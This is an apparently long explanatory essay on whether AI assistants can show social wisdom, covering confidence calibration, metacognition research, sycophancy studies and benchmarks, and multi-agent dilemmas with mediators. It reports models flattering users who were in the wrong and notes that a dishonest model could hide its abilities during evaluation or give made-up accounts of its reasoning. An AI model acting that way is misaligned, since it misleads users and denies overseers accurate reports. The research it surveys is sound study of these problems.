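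The immediate safety benefit is that a surgical robot or tax adviser with an accurate picture of its own limits is less likely to fail where people rely on it. More ambitiously, Johnson and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with good strategies for reasoning rather than with the "right" values, since people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction. A system with this bias holds back if an action risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. The group also wants institutions to channel the behaviour of AI systems, as governments and markets channel people's.

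The proposal reduces what designers must settle in advance. They could agree that an assistant should find out what the mother wants without agreeing on how much her wishes count. But somebody still has to choose values when deciding which norms the system consults, and doing nothing can also cause harm, since a mother left alone in an unsuitable house may fall again.

All four gains are predictions based on an analogy with human wisdom. According to the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the team next plans to work with industry on computational models of human wisdom to guide AI design.

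### When a question is worth asking

Part of intellectual humility can be worked out with arithmetic. Suppose a user thinks a colleague has taken credit for her work and asks an assistant whether to confront him. Advice to confront him is worth +10 if he is at fault and −20 if he is not, while silence is worth 0. Asking for his side first subtracts 1 and, for simplicity, is assumed to reveal whether he did it, so she confronts him only if he did.

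If the probability that he is at fault is p, confronting him is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Asking first is worth 10p − 1.

| Probability that he is at fault | Confront him now | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | Silence |
| 50% | −5 | +4 | Ask |
| 70% | +1 | +6 | Ask |
| 95% | +8.5 | +8.5 | Confront or ask |
| 99% | +9.7 | +8.9 | Confront |

Asking is worthwhile when the adviser is between 10% and 95% sure. Below that range, the likely benefit is too small to justify the question, and above it, the adviser is sure enough not to need to ask.

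An overconfident adviser will give bad advice even if it does this calculation perfectly. Suppose it is 98% sure that the colleague is at fault in each of a hundred cases, but the colleague is at fault in only 70. It will advise confrontation without asking first every time. The 70 justified confrontations gain 700 points and the 30 unjust ones lose 600, for a net gain of 100. Asking first would have gained 600.

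The result does not depend much on the colleague's honesty. If a guilty colleague talked his way out of it half the time, asking would still be worth +2.5 at 70% confidence, against +1 for confronting him at once. The result depends much more on the −20 assigned to a false accusation. An adviser that cared mainly about its user might count a false accusation as only −5, because most of the harm falls on the colleague. It would then stop asking at 80% confidence instead of 95%. An adviser therefore needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and to give the absent person's interests proper weight when judging how much an error would matter.

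Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) argue in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* that a system's monitoring of itself is metacognitive only if the results are available to evaluate or control what it does next. An assistant that reports "70% confident" and recommends a confrontation anyway has only attached a number to its answer. To meet this standard, it would have to treat 70% as too low for an accusation, ask a question instead, and ideally remember the result for later cases. Ji and colleagues add that the people and institutions around the system affect whether this works. A good question doesn't help if the interface hides it or the user is used to clicking past such questions.

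### Training a model to know how sure it is

Standard training does little to make a model report its confidence accurately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For tasks with checkable results, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, since a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance both earn 0.

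*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training reward that depends on confidence as well as correctness. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A correct answer given with 90% confidence receives 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

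A little algebra shows why this rewards honesty. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, and the reward is then p². A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it says 70%, and about 0.42 if it says 97%. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn nothing, even though the confidence would be perfectly accurate, whereas an honest attempt earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

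Researchers have since varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning as well as the confidence attached to its answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to compare the Brier reward with one based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible answers. Low entropy means the model strongly favors an answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

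In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated which of the two a model learns to report. They trained ten openly available models, of about three to nine billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from five sets covering science, medicine and arithmetic, and each question had four or ten options. The researchers used about 90% of each set for training and the rest for testing, and split the questions by topic, so that a model might train on one branch of medicine and be tested on another.

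The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. The comparison is not quite fair, because the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity through a small added component. Some of the gain may therefore come from the change in how confidence was measured.

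Yax and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more a model's confidence reflected its consistency rather than its accuracy. For one model tested on medical questions, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. It was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. When the researchers trained models on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency.

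Yax and colleagues offer a reason why a model's confidence would follow its consistency more closely than its accuracy. A model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so the firmness of its belief is the best general signal it has of whether it is right. It can learn how often it is actually right only in familiar areas, much as an outsider could by watching it. The researchers cite work suggesting that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

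The experiment used small models and factual questions, without written reasoning, so it provides no direct evidence about social judgement, but it does suggest a danger. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to read short, blunt emails as hostile. It will judge the colleague guilty every time, and on an unfamiliar case that consistency will register as high confidence, so the model will skip the question that could have corrected it. The training also worked best on familiar cases, and social cases are hard to make familiar to a model because they seldom have known correct answers.

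Liu, Gani and colleagues concluded in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 review, that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. Overconfidence is the most common fault, although some models were underconfident on a coaching task. In studies by Cash and colleagues, models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. Sha and colleagues found that long written reasoning could improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them, but they tested only digit manipulation. Models did better than people at telling their likely successes from their likely failures in a few tasks, such as predicting American football games, but these tests often had fewer than 50 examples. Larger models also tend to do better, but the evidence comes from few models and scattered tasks.

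Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. An adviser that gave every accused colleague a 70% chance of being at fault would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of them were, but it could not tell which accusations were doubtful. Sensitivity matters most when asking is burdensome. The scale on which a model reports its confidence also affects the result. Dai found that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of their responses fall on three values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 works better. An adviser that has to decide whether its confidence is above or below 95% would need finer distinctions than that.

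A model may also fail to act on a signal of doubt. The survey reports that models can hold information that predicts their failures and still not adapt to it, the gap Ji and colleagues warn about. It is unclear whether training closes this gap in general. Steyvers and colleagues had to train models on several confidence tasks before the skill carried over well to others. Later work that used a model's self-assessment as part of its reward reported broader improvement. However, a dishonest model could use greater self-awareness to hide its abilities during an evaluation.

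### Training it to ask, and to reason

An adviser that can detect its own uncertainty might still guess, so developers would also have to reward it for asking. In the colleague example, a second model could play the user and reveal some facts only when the assistant asks. The reward could be the value of the final advice minus a small penalty for each question. Without that penalty, the assistant might learn to ask too many questions. Training would also need cases in which a question is pointless, perhaps because the user has already said that the colleague admitted it. Yang and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, used a similar idea for agents that must decide when to seek help from a human expert.

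A fixed penalty for each question is too simple when people are involved. The assistant usually hears only from the user, so if it asks what her colleague says, it will get her version of his side. The right penalty also varies. If a woman is afraid of a violent partner, telling her to ask for his side could put her in danger, and a model that had learned a penalty of 1 for every question would give terrible advice. The reward must therefore depend on who has to ask and what may happen to them.

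Johnson and colleagues also want to train reasoning directly. Ordinary training scores a model's output, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons and learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without the thinking behind them. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate, then training it to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, the model could state both its strategy and its answer, and receive a reward only if the combination is right. In the colleague case, "ask him first" would receive no reward if the stated reason was that one should always avoid conflict.

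This method still scores only what the model writes. If models make up explanations of their reasoning, a reward for wise explanations may improve the explanations without changing the decisions. Changing the facts is a partial check, as it is for moral competence. For example, a model that recommends asking because the evidence is weak should no longer recommend it once the user produces an email in which the colleague admits everything.

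Training may not be enough. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic view with a squirrel, which no amount of exposure to language will teach to talk. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and within each step information does not flow back from later layers to earlier ones, which may leave them badly equipped to reflect on their own thinking. The article lists design changes that might help, including separate modules that audit a system's reasoning and checkpoints where the system must pause and seek outside verification if its confidence is too low. The pessimism is not fully convincing, because a model that writes out its reasoning can read it back and revise it. Johnson and colleagues themselves mention evidence that a model planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse.

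### The objection from intuition

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an essay for the 2024 competition on automating wisdom, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that a machine can put wisdom into words. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. Experienced firefighters can sense that a building is dangerous without knowing how they know, and a wise person may likewise see what a family needs. Such a person can easily tell others the conclusion but cannot really justify it, because they may have thought of their reasons afterwards.

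AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, had one part that could suggest strong moves almost instantly after training on vast numbers of games, and another that searched methodically through possible continuations. The essay compares wisdom to the first part and careful reasoning to the second. Early AGI systems may develop better intuitions than people, but people will not yet have good reason to trust them. The essay therefore prefers a "Peter Singer AI", which would work out the implications of widely shared moral intuitions in steps that people can check, to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights they would have to take on faith. Humans would still supply the moral intuitions. One commenter agreed, and wanted developers to improve a model's faithful written reasoning rather than the unspoken judgements it makes before writing anything.

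One reply is that the objection uses a different definition of wisdom. Much of what Johnson and colleagues call wisdom is noticing a gap, asking for the missing fact and comparing perspectives, and a user can watch an assistant do these things. But this reply is incomplete, because the assistant's sense that something is missing may itself be an intuition. Johnson and colleagues also concede that a model's account of its own thinking may be a reconstruction.

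A better reply is that people can often test an intuition without knowing where it came from. A doctor with an unexplained feeling that a patient is in danger can order a blood test. AlphaGo worked in much the same way, using search to examine moves chosen by its trained judgement. If an assistant has a hunch that the mother does not want to leave, it can suggest that someone ask her, and the daughter loses little if the hunch is wrong. Careful reasoning needs such hunches too, because an argument can be transparent at every step and still fail to consider what the mother wants.

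The objection still holds where testing is hard or impossible. If the assistant had an intuition that the family should sell the house this month, nobody could easily find out whether it was right, and the sale would be hard to undo. The essay seems right that in such cases the assistant should either give reasons the family can check or leave the recommendation out.

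## How is social judgement measured, and how do current models do?

Training a model in social judgement requires a way to tell good judgement from bad. Psychologists have worked on this problem the longest, but they designed their tests for people.

In the Berlin test, people think aloud about a stranger's problem, such as the 15-year-old's wish to leave home. In the newer Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza, Igor Grossmann and colleagues published in 2018, participants recall a recent conflict from their own lives and answer questions that bring back the details. They then rate how much they considered the other person's side, looked for a compromise or allowed that they might be wrong. People can still overrate themselves, but that is probably harder when they have just recalled a particular conflict in detail than when someone simply asks how open-minded they are.

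A language model has had no quarrels, so it could answer this scale only by inventing one. It can take the Berlin test and would probably get good marks, but they would be weaker evidence of how it thinks than a person's marks are. A person who mentions the girl's safety, her parents' reasons and the chance of being mistaken has had to think of each point on the spot. A model has learned from a great many advice columns that good answers mention such things. The test also presents the problem as difficult and prompts the test-taker to say what one could consider, whereas the daughter in the earlier example asks only how to persuade her brother to sell the house. A model might therefore write a good answer about the girl but draft the daughter's letter without mentioning the mother.

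*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers metacognition and awareness of other people, warns that results can depend on the wording of a prompt and that models may have seen the test material in training. The second concern applies to the Berlin problems, which psychologists have published and discussed for decades.

### Social competencies and role-play

Computer scientists usually test for social intelligence instead of wisdom, and they divide it into parts. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) lists six competencies, five of which come from a psychological model of human social intelligence. Social perception picks up relevant signals, such as tension in someone's posture. Social knowledge covers facts and norms, and social memory stores what one has learned about oneself and others. Social reasoning draws inferences from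 all of this. Social creativity, which the paper links to theory of mind, is the ability to think through how a social situation might have been different. The sixth competency is interaction, in which each party keeps adjusting to the other.

None of the six concerns what the skill is used for, so an assistant could have all of them and still help the daughter manipulate her brother.

Mathur and her co-authors found 3,257 papers on socially intelligent AI from 1979 to 2023. In the representative papers they examined, researchers commonly trained a model on recordings or texts to predict a label that outside observers had agreed on, such as "engaged" or "angry". Mathur and her co-authors object that observers and participants often understand an interaction differently, and that a majority vote hides the disagreement. For example, observers of a family argument might all label a brother hostile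 when he is frightened of losing the last place that reminds him of his father. Researchers had also studied split-second signals and short conversations much more than anything that takes days or years.

Interactive tests avoid some of the limits of fixed questions. The best known is SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. It places two agents in a scenario, such as a negotiation over a second-hand item, and gives each a character and a private goal. After they have talked, a judge scores each agent on seven dimensions:

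- whether it achieved its goal
- whether it behaved believably and in character
- what new information it gained
- whether it kept its secrets
- what happened to the relationship
- whether it broke social rules or laws
- what it gained or lost materially

The judge can be a person or a language model, and the original study mostly used GPT-4. When GPT-4 also played a character, it achieved the character's goals less often than people did in the hardest scenarios. That result is now only of historical interest, but later researchers still use the study's design.

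The seven scores cover much more than a quiz can, but the manipulative daughter, who waits until her mother has a fall to suggest selling the house, would still score well. She would achieve her goal, stay in character, conceal her plan and profit from the house. Her relationship score would drop only if the judge could foresee how her brother will feel when he works out what she did. Her mother receives no score because she takes no part in the conversation.

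Tests like this also depend on how well one model can play the person another model is dealing with. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed simulations in which language models stand in for members of a society. Many of the researchers had checked only whether the simulated people seemed believable, and even the most careful checks did not establish that the simulations were accurate enough for their purpose. Models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group. A simulated mother might cling to her home only because old women in stories do, and an assistant that dealt with her tactfully would not have shown that it could do the same with a real mother.

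### How often models side with the user

Research on sycophancy has a narrower focus, whether an assistant takes the user's side when it should not, and has produced the best evidence so far about real conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and compared the models with people where they could.

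On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was on average 48% higher. They probably mean percentage points rather than a relative difference, because the article's figure labels each model with its distance from the human 39%. That would put the average model at about 87%. The rate excludes answers that were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication, which left 885 of the requests for the median model. They report that the pattern held when they counted the excluded answers in different ways.

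The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of clearing the writer is 0% by design. The models cleared the writer 51% of the time on average. According to a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the models had to reply with one of two verdicts and nothing else. Random guessing would also have cleared about half the writers, so this result alone cannot separate flattery from poor judgement. On a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%, with no human comparison.

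### What endorsement does to people

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested the effect on users. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum in which the community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns.

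Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much an approving reply changed these ratings, compared with a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
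| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect was much smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a view, but their willingness to repair still clearly fell (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points). Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either judgement, although participants trusted the writer more when they were told it was a person. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

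One likely reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

The experiments had no neutral condition, a weakness that affects how to read every number in the table. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one model in the live chat to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore measure the difference between people who heard approval and people who heard condemnation, but not how much of that difference came from flattery, since the condemnation may have moved people just as far in the other direction. The researchers explain that users often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, which is a fair reason for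 leaving them out, but a group that had no conversation would have helped.

The researchers also did not know who was at fault in the live conflicts, because they heard only the participant's account. Less willingness to apologise is a bad result if the participant behaved badly, but a model that talked a blameless participant into apologising would harm them. The imagined dilemmas are better on this point because the Reddit community had at least reached a verdict on them.

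### Newer models

The preprint's model tests ran from March to August 2025, and most of those models were old by the autumn of 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer ones with ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark from Cheng's group. They wanted to know whether chatbots behave the same on their public websites as through the programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use. A review of 113 sycophancy studies had found that 96% relied mainly on APIs.

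ELEPHANT tests models for four behaviours. The first three are validating the user's feelings or conduct, softening criticism until it is indirect, and accepting the user's description of the situation without question. Klem and Peters tested for these with 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed, and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. The fourth, moral sycophancy, is siding with whoever is asking. To test for it, they gave each model 1,000 conflicts twice, once as told by the person Reddit had cleared and once from the side of the person at fault. They counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both people.

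| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These totals combine all four behaviours, but the results vary a good deal by behaviour and model. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API but 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm, which would explain why the behaviours were usually more common on the websites, though their design could not test this. They tentatively connect DeepSeek's reversal with a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same Chinese company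 runs both the website and the API.

Giving a model both sides of the story improves on Cheng's forced verdicts. A model that answered at random would clear both people only 25% of the time, so chance cannot explain DeepSeek's 82.3%. Leniency still could, because a model that hardly ever blames anyone would clear both people even if it had no tendency to please the user. Researchers could check this by having a bystander tell each version of the story. If the model still cleared everyone, it would be lenient, and if it started to assign blame, it would have been siding with the user.

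The test also gives the model only one person's account of a quarrel and requires an immediate verdict without explanation. The model therefore can't ask what the other person says happened, as a sensible friend would, though that may be the wisest response.

Klem and Peters show that newer models often still side with the user in conflicts where other people would not. Their work also suggests that API tests often understate this tendency in the products the public uses. It replicates only part of Cheng's work, because it had no new human comparison group and did not study the effect on users.

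Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, compared ten models from American and Chinese companies on 20 real conflicts from work and private life. Each model answered every conflict five times, and all ten models then rated the answers on six statements, such as that the assistant was siding with the user just to please them. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 received the highest sycophancy ratings, with averages above 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the lowest. The models gave more sycophantic answers to private conflicts than to conflicts at work.

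There are reasons to be cautious about these rankings. One of the six statements is that the answer matched the user's view, which isn't a fault if the user was right. Klem and Peters also cite earlier work in which Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) argues that a validated measure is needed because personal questions, unlike math questions, have no answer key.

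### Do people want to hear that they are right?

Cheng's participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In two of the experiments, approving replies also made participants 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to fix the problem, because the behaviour that harms users also makes them more likely to return.

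Yu and Rau's findings are more encouraging. Before testing the models, they showed 1,003 people replies at five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to extravagant praise. Ratings of trust and competence were highest for the neutral or mildly supportive replies and lower for the critical and flattering ones. Cheng's participants had to choose, in effect, between approval and rebuke, and they might have rated a reply that acknowledged their feelings and then questioned their conduct above both.

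The curve was different in private conflicts about relationships, where extravagant praise made the assistant seem warmer again. Yu and Rau's participants were also reading scenarios that the researchers had written, and people may miss flattery about their own quarrels that they would easily spot in an invented one.

A model can also be low in sycophancy and still have poor judgement. One that blamed every user would get a perfect score on Cheng's Reddit posts. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which describes a training method for reducing sycophancy, therefore also reports how often models become too critical. It cautions that less sycophancy relative to a benchmark does not establish which response is best for the user.

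### What the public takes for social intelligence

Developers could measure social judgement by asking people about it, if people could recognise good social judgement. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 adults in the United States in April 2026. They found that 89% said they had dealt with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5% agreed that current agents have social intelligence.

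Participants also described in their own words what had given them that impression, or what would. The commonest answers were:

- managing the flow of a conversation (36.0%)
- communicating like a human (31.5%)
- grasping the user's intention or situation (30.0%)
- recognising emotions (29.5%)
- expressing empathy (27.0%)
- offering help without being asked (25.0%)
- doing the task well (23.5%)

Only 12.0% mentioned remembering things across conversations, and 3.0% mentioned being trustworthy. The sample was small, and participants had read a definition of social intelligence before answering, so the order matters more than the exact percentages.

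These abilities all concern how the agent treats the person it is talking to. None of the twelve abilities the researchers sorted the answers into involves being fair to someone outside the conversation or telling users something they would rather not hear. The daughter's assistant could show all twelve while helping her sell the house her mother lives in without consulting her mother.

Separate ratings suggest that people do connect social intelligence with ethics. People who thought that current agents understand right and wrong were more likely to call them socially intelligent, with a correlation of .549. The correlation for responding well to emotions was higher, at .636. But a correlation between two impressions doesn't show whether either is accurate, and Mathur and colleagues insist on separating the abilities an agent reliably demonstrates from those users attribute to it.

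In Cheng's experiments, participants often called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the model approved as when it disapproved. Those who considered their adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. User ratings can therefore show whether an assistant seems wise, but training a model on them might make its bad advice more persuasive.

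### What a sound test would need

A better test would start with facts hidden from the assistant. Researchers could write two cases that open with the same message from the daughter, but the mother would like to move in one and dreads moving in the other. An assistant that gives the same firm advice in both cases will be wrong in one of them. To do well in both, it would have to ask what the mother wants or suggest that the daughter ask her. As in training, it would lose points for needless questions.

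The test would also have to represent the people who are absent from the conversation. The daughter, the brother and the mother could each bring the same conflict to the assistant, as in the paired Reddit cases, except that the assistant could ask questions and explain itself. Its advice could differ, because each of them can do different things, but its account of who owns the house, who is entitled to decide and what remains unknown should change only if one of them supplies a new fact. Real people in similar positions could then read the conversations and say whether the assistant had described their side fairly, which would be safer than relying on a model to imagine an elderly woman's view.

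Role-play cannot show what happens after a conversation, so some of the evidence would have to come from following real users over time. Cheng's participants reported their intentions immediately after the conversation, but someone who intends to apologise may never do it, and the apology may not mend anything. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to different assistants and contact them again after several months. The differences would probably be small because so much else happens in a family in that time, and such a trial might need many more than the 800 people in the live chat.

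The results would also depend on whom the researchers contacted. Suppose they asked all three members of the family to rate the outcome from 0 to 10. After a sale, the daughter gives it 9, the brother 6 and the mother 1. In a similar family that paid for help at home instead, the ratings are 6, 5 and 5. Both outcomes average 5.3, but a survey of users alone would favour the sale. The researchers would have to report each person's rating separately and say openly how they weigh a severe loss to one person against moderate gains to others, which is a moral choice they can't settle by testing.

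Those ratings would be hard to get, because the mother and brother never agreed to take part and the daughter may not want them to know she asked a machine about them. Families in which all three would answer a researcher's questions are probably the ones that get on best, so the trial would miss many of the quarrels in which bad advice does the most damage.

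## Can socially wise assistants still produce bad results together?

If the daughter who wants her mother's house sold can consult an assistant, so can her brother, and the two assistants may end up negotiating with each other. Tests that examine one assistant at a time cannot show what happens when they negotiate.

Tennenholtz and Madmon argue in *Artificial Social Intelligence* that AI research as a whole neglects how agents affect one another. Alignment research mostly deals with one model at a time. But AI agents increasingly act for different owners and react to one another, so the outcome depends on how they interact, and improving each agent separately can make it worse. Tennenholtz and Madmon want researchers to study the entire "ecosystem" of agents, people and institutions. They call this study artificial social intelligence, although "social intelligence" usually means an individual's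 skill with people.

### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Their clearest example is lending, which Ronen Gradwohl, Eilam Shapira and Tennenholtz studied in 2025. A lender meets a common fairness standard called equal opportunity if it approves creditworthy applicants from every group at the same rate. Gradwohl and his co-authors showed that every lender in a market can meet this standard while the market as a whole treats the groups very differently.

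Two lenders can each treat two groups equally and still produce an unequal result together. Suppose each lender approves half of the creditworthy applicants in group A and half of those in group B. The lenders judge group A from different records, so their decisions are independent and 75% of its applicants get at least one offer. They judge group B from the same credit file and approve the same people, so only 50% get an offer. An inspector who checked either lender alone would find nothing wrong. The same gap would appear if the lenders' decisions were independent for both groups but group B could reach only one of the lenders.

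Gradwohl and his co-authors also trained each lending model to meet the standard and then measured fairness across the market. According to an earlier version of Tennenholtz and Madmon's paper, the deviation from market-wide fairness in one experiment was 75–82% with a dataset of 300 and 26–34% with one of 100,000. More data reduced the deviation in all four experiments but removed it in only one.

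### The research programme

Tennenholtz and Madmon describe three other areas of research. One is web search, where publishers now use AI agents to edit their pages to rank higher. An editing agent built on the language model Llama scored 0.640 for promoting its pages when a Llama model also did the ranking, but 0.084 when the ranker was BM25, an older program that matches words. Human writers scored below 0.08 with either ranker. A page can therefore rise in the rankings because its publisher chose the right software, whether or not the page has become more useful.

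In markets, agents bargain for buyers and sellers in ordinary language. Shapira and colleagues built an environment called GLEE to test this and found that no model did best against every opponent. A trader's choice of model is therefore a strategic move in what they call a meta-game. The best result for both sides did not always come from using the same model.

Speed limits allow for human drivers' slow reactions, and self-driving cars could safely follow different rules, including ones that change with traffic. In experiments by Kraicer and colleagues, well-designed rules that applied to only one kind of driver reduced congestion.

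As a next step, Tennenholtz and Madmon want a common theory and common tests. In textbook game theory, players choose actions and everyone knows the payoffs, but in these ecosystems people choose models that keep learning, and researchers must estimate the payoffs by running the models against one another many times. The tests would vary the models, their instructions and the rules of the institution around them, and measure welfare, fairness and stability across the whole system.

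The programme is still mostly a call for research, and its use of "alignment" is loose. In the search example, the word means that the editing agent and the ranker work well together. This helps the publisher, but someone searching for medical advice may be worse off if the page best matched to the ranker appears above the most accurate one.

### A dilemma for two assistants

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how sensible individual choices lead to a bad joint result. Suppose the mother stays in her house and the siblings ask their assistants to divide her care. Each assistant can cooperate by honestly reporting how much time and money its user could spare, or defect by understating it. If both cooperate, the plan works and each sibling gains 3. If both defect, the care is patchy and each gains 1. If only one defects, its user gains 5 by leaving the work to the other sibling,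 who gets 0.

The daughter's assistant can get her more by defecting, whatever her brother's assistant does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if his cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if his defects. The same is true for him, so two assistants that each serve their own user will both defect, and the siblings will get 1 each when they could have had 3.

More considerate assistants could avoid this. Suppose an assistant values each point for the other sibling at w points for its own user. If the other assistant cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates if w is more than two-thirds. If the other assistant defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is more than one-quarter. So if each assistant gives the other sibling more than two-thirds of the weight it gives its own user, both will cooperate without outside help.

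This is a good argument for building concern for others into each agent, but the siblings also choose which assistants to use. The daughter does better with a single-minded assistant whichever kind her brother has. She gains 5 rather than 3 if his is considerate, and 1 rather than 0 if his is single-minded. The siblings therefore face the same dilemma when they choose assistants. A developer who makes an assistant considerate cannot stop its users from switching to a rival.

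### Adding a mediator

A mediator is a third party that acts for those who ask it to and leaves everyone else free to act for themselves. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma that has different payoffs. A mediator has a plan for every group of players that might delegate to it. In the siblings' case, the mediator cooperates for both siblings if both assistants delegate, but if only one does, it defects on that sibling's behalf.

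The table gives the daughter's payoff for each pair of choices. The brother's payoffs mirror hers.

| Her assistant | His defects | His cooperates | His delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Delegates | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If the brother's assistant delegates, the daughter gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on her own. The same is true for the brother, so when both delegate, each gets 3 and neither can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Delegating also never gives the daughter less than another choice would, whatever her brother does.

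The mediator has to defect for a lone delegator, even though this looks unfriendly. If it always cooperated, the brother could stay out, defect and collect 5. A mediator that maximised only the siblings' total would make this mistake, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Ivanov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained mediators and agents together. When a mediator learned only to maximise welfare, agents sometimes refused to use it, either because its plans did not suit them or because they could exploit the agents that did use it. The researchers solved this by training the mediator to take account of each agent's reasons for delegating.

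Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If the brother's assistant defects, the daughter gets 1 whether hers defects or delegates, so she gains nothing by delegating. A small fee for delegating would give her a reason not to. With a fee of 0.1, she gets 2.9 from delegating if her brother also delegates and 0.9 if he defects, while defecting gives her 1 for certain. She should then delegate only if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that he will.

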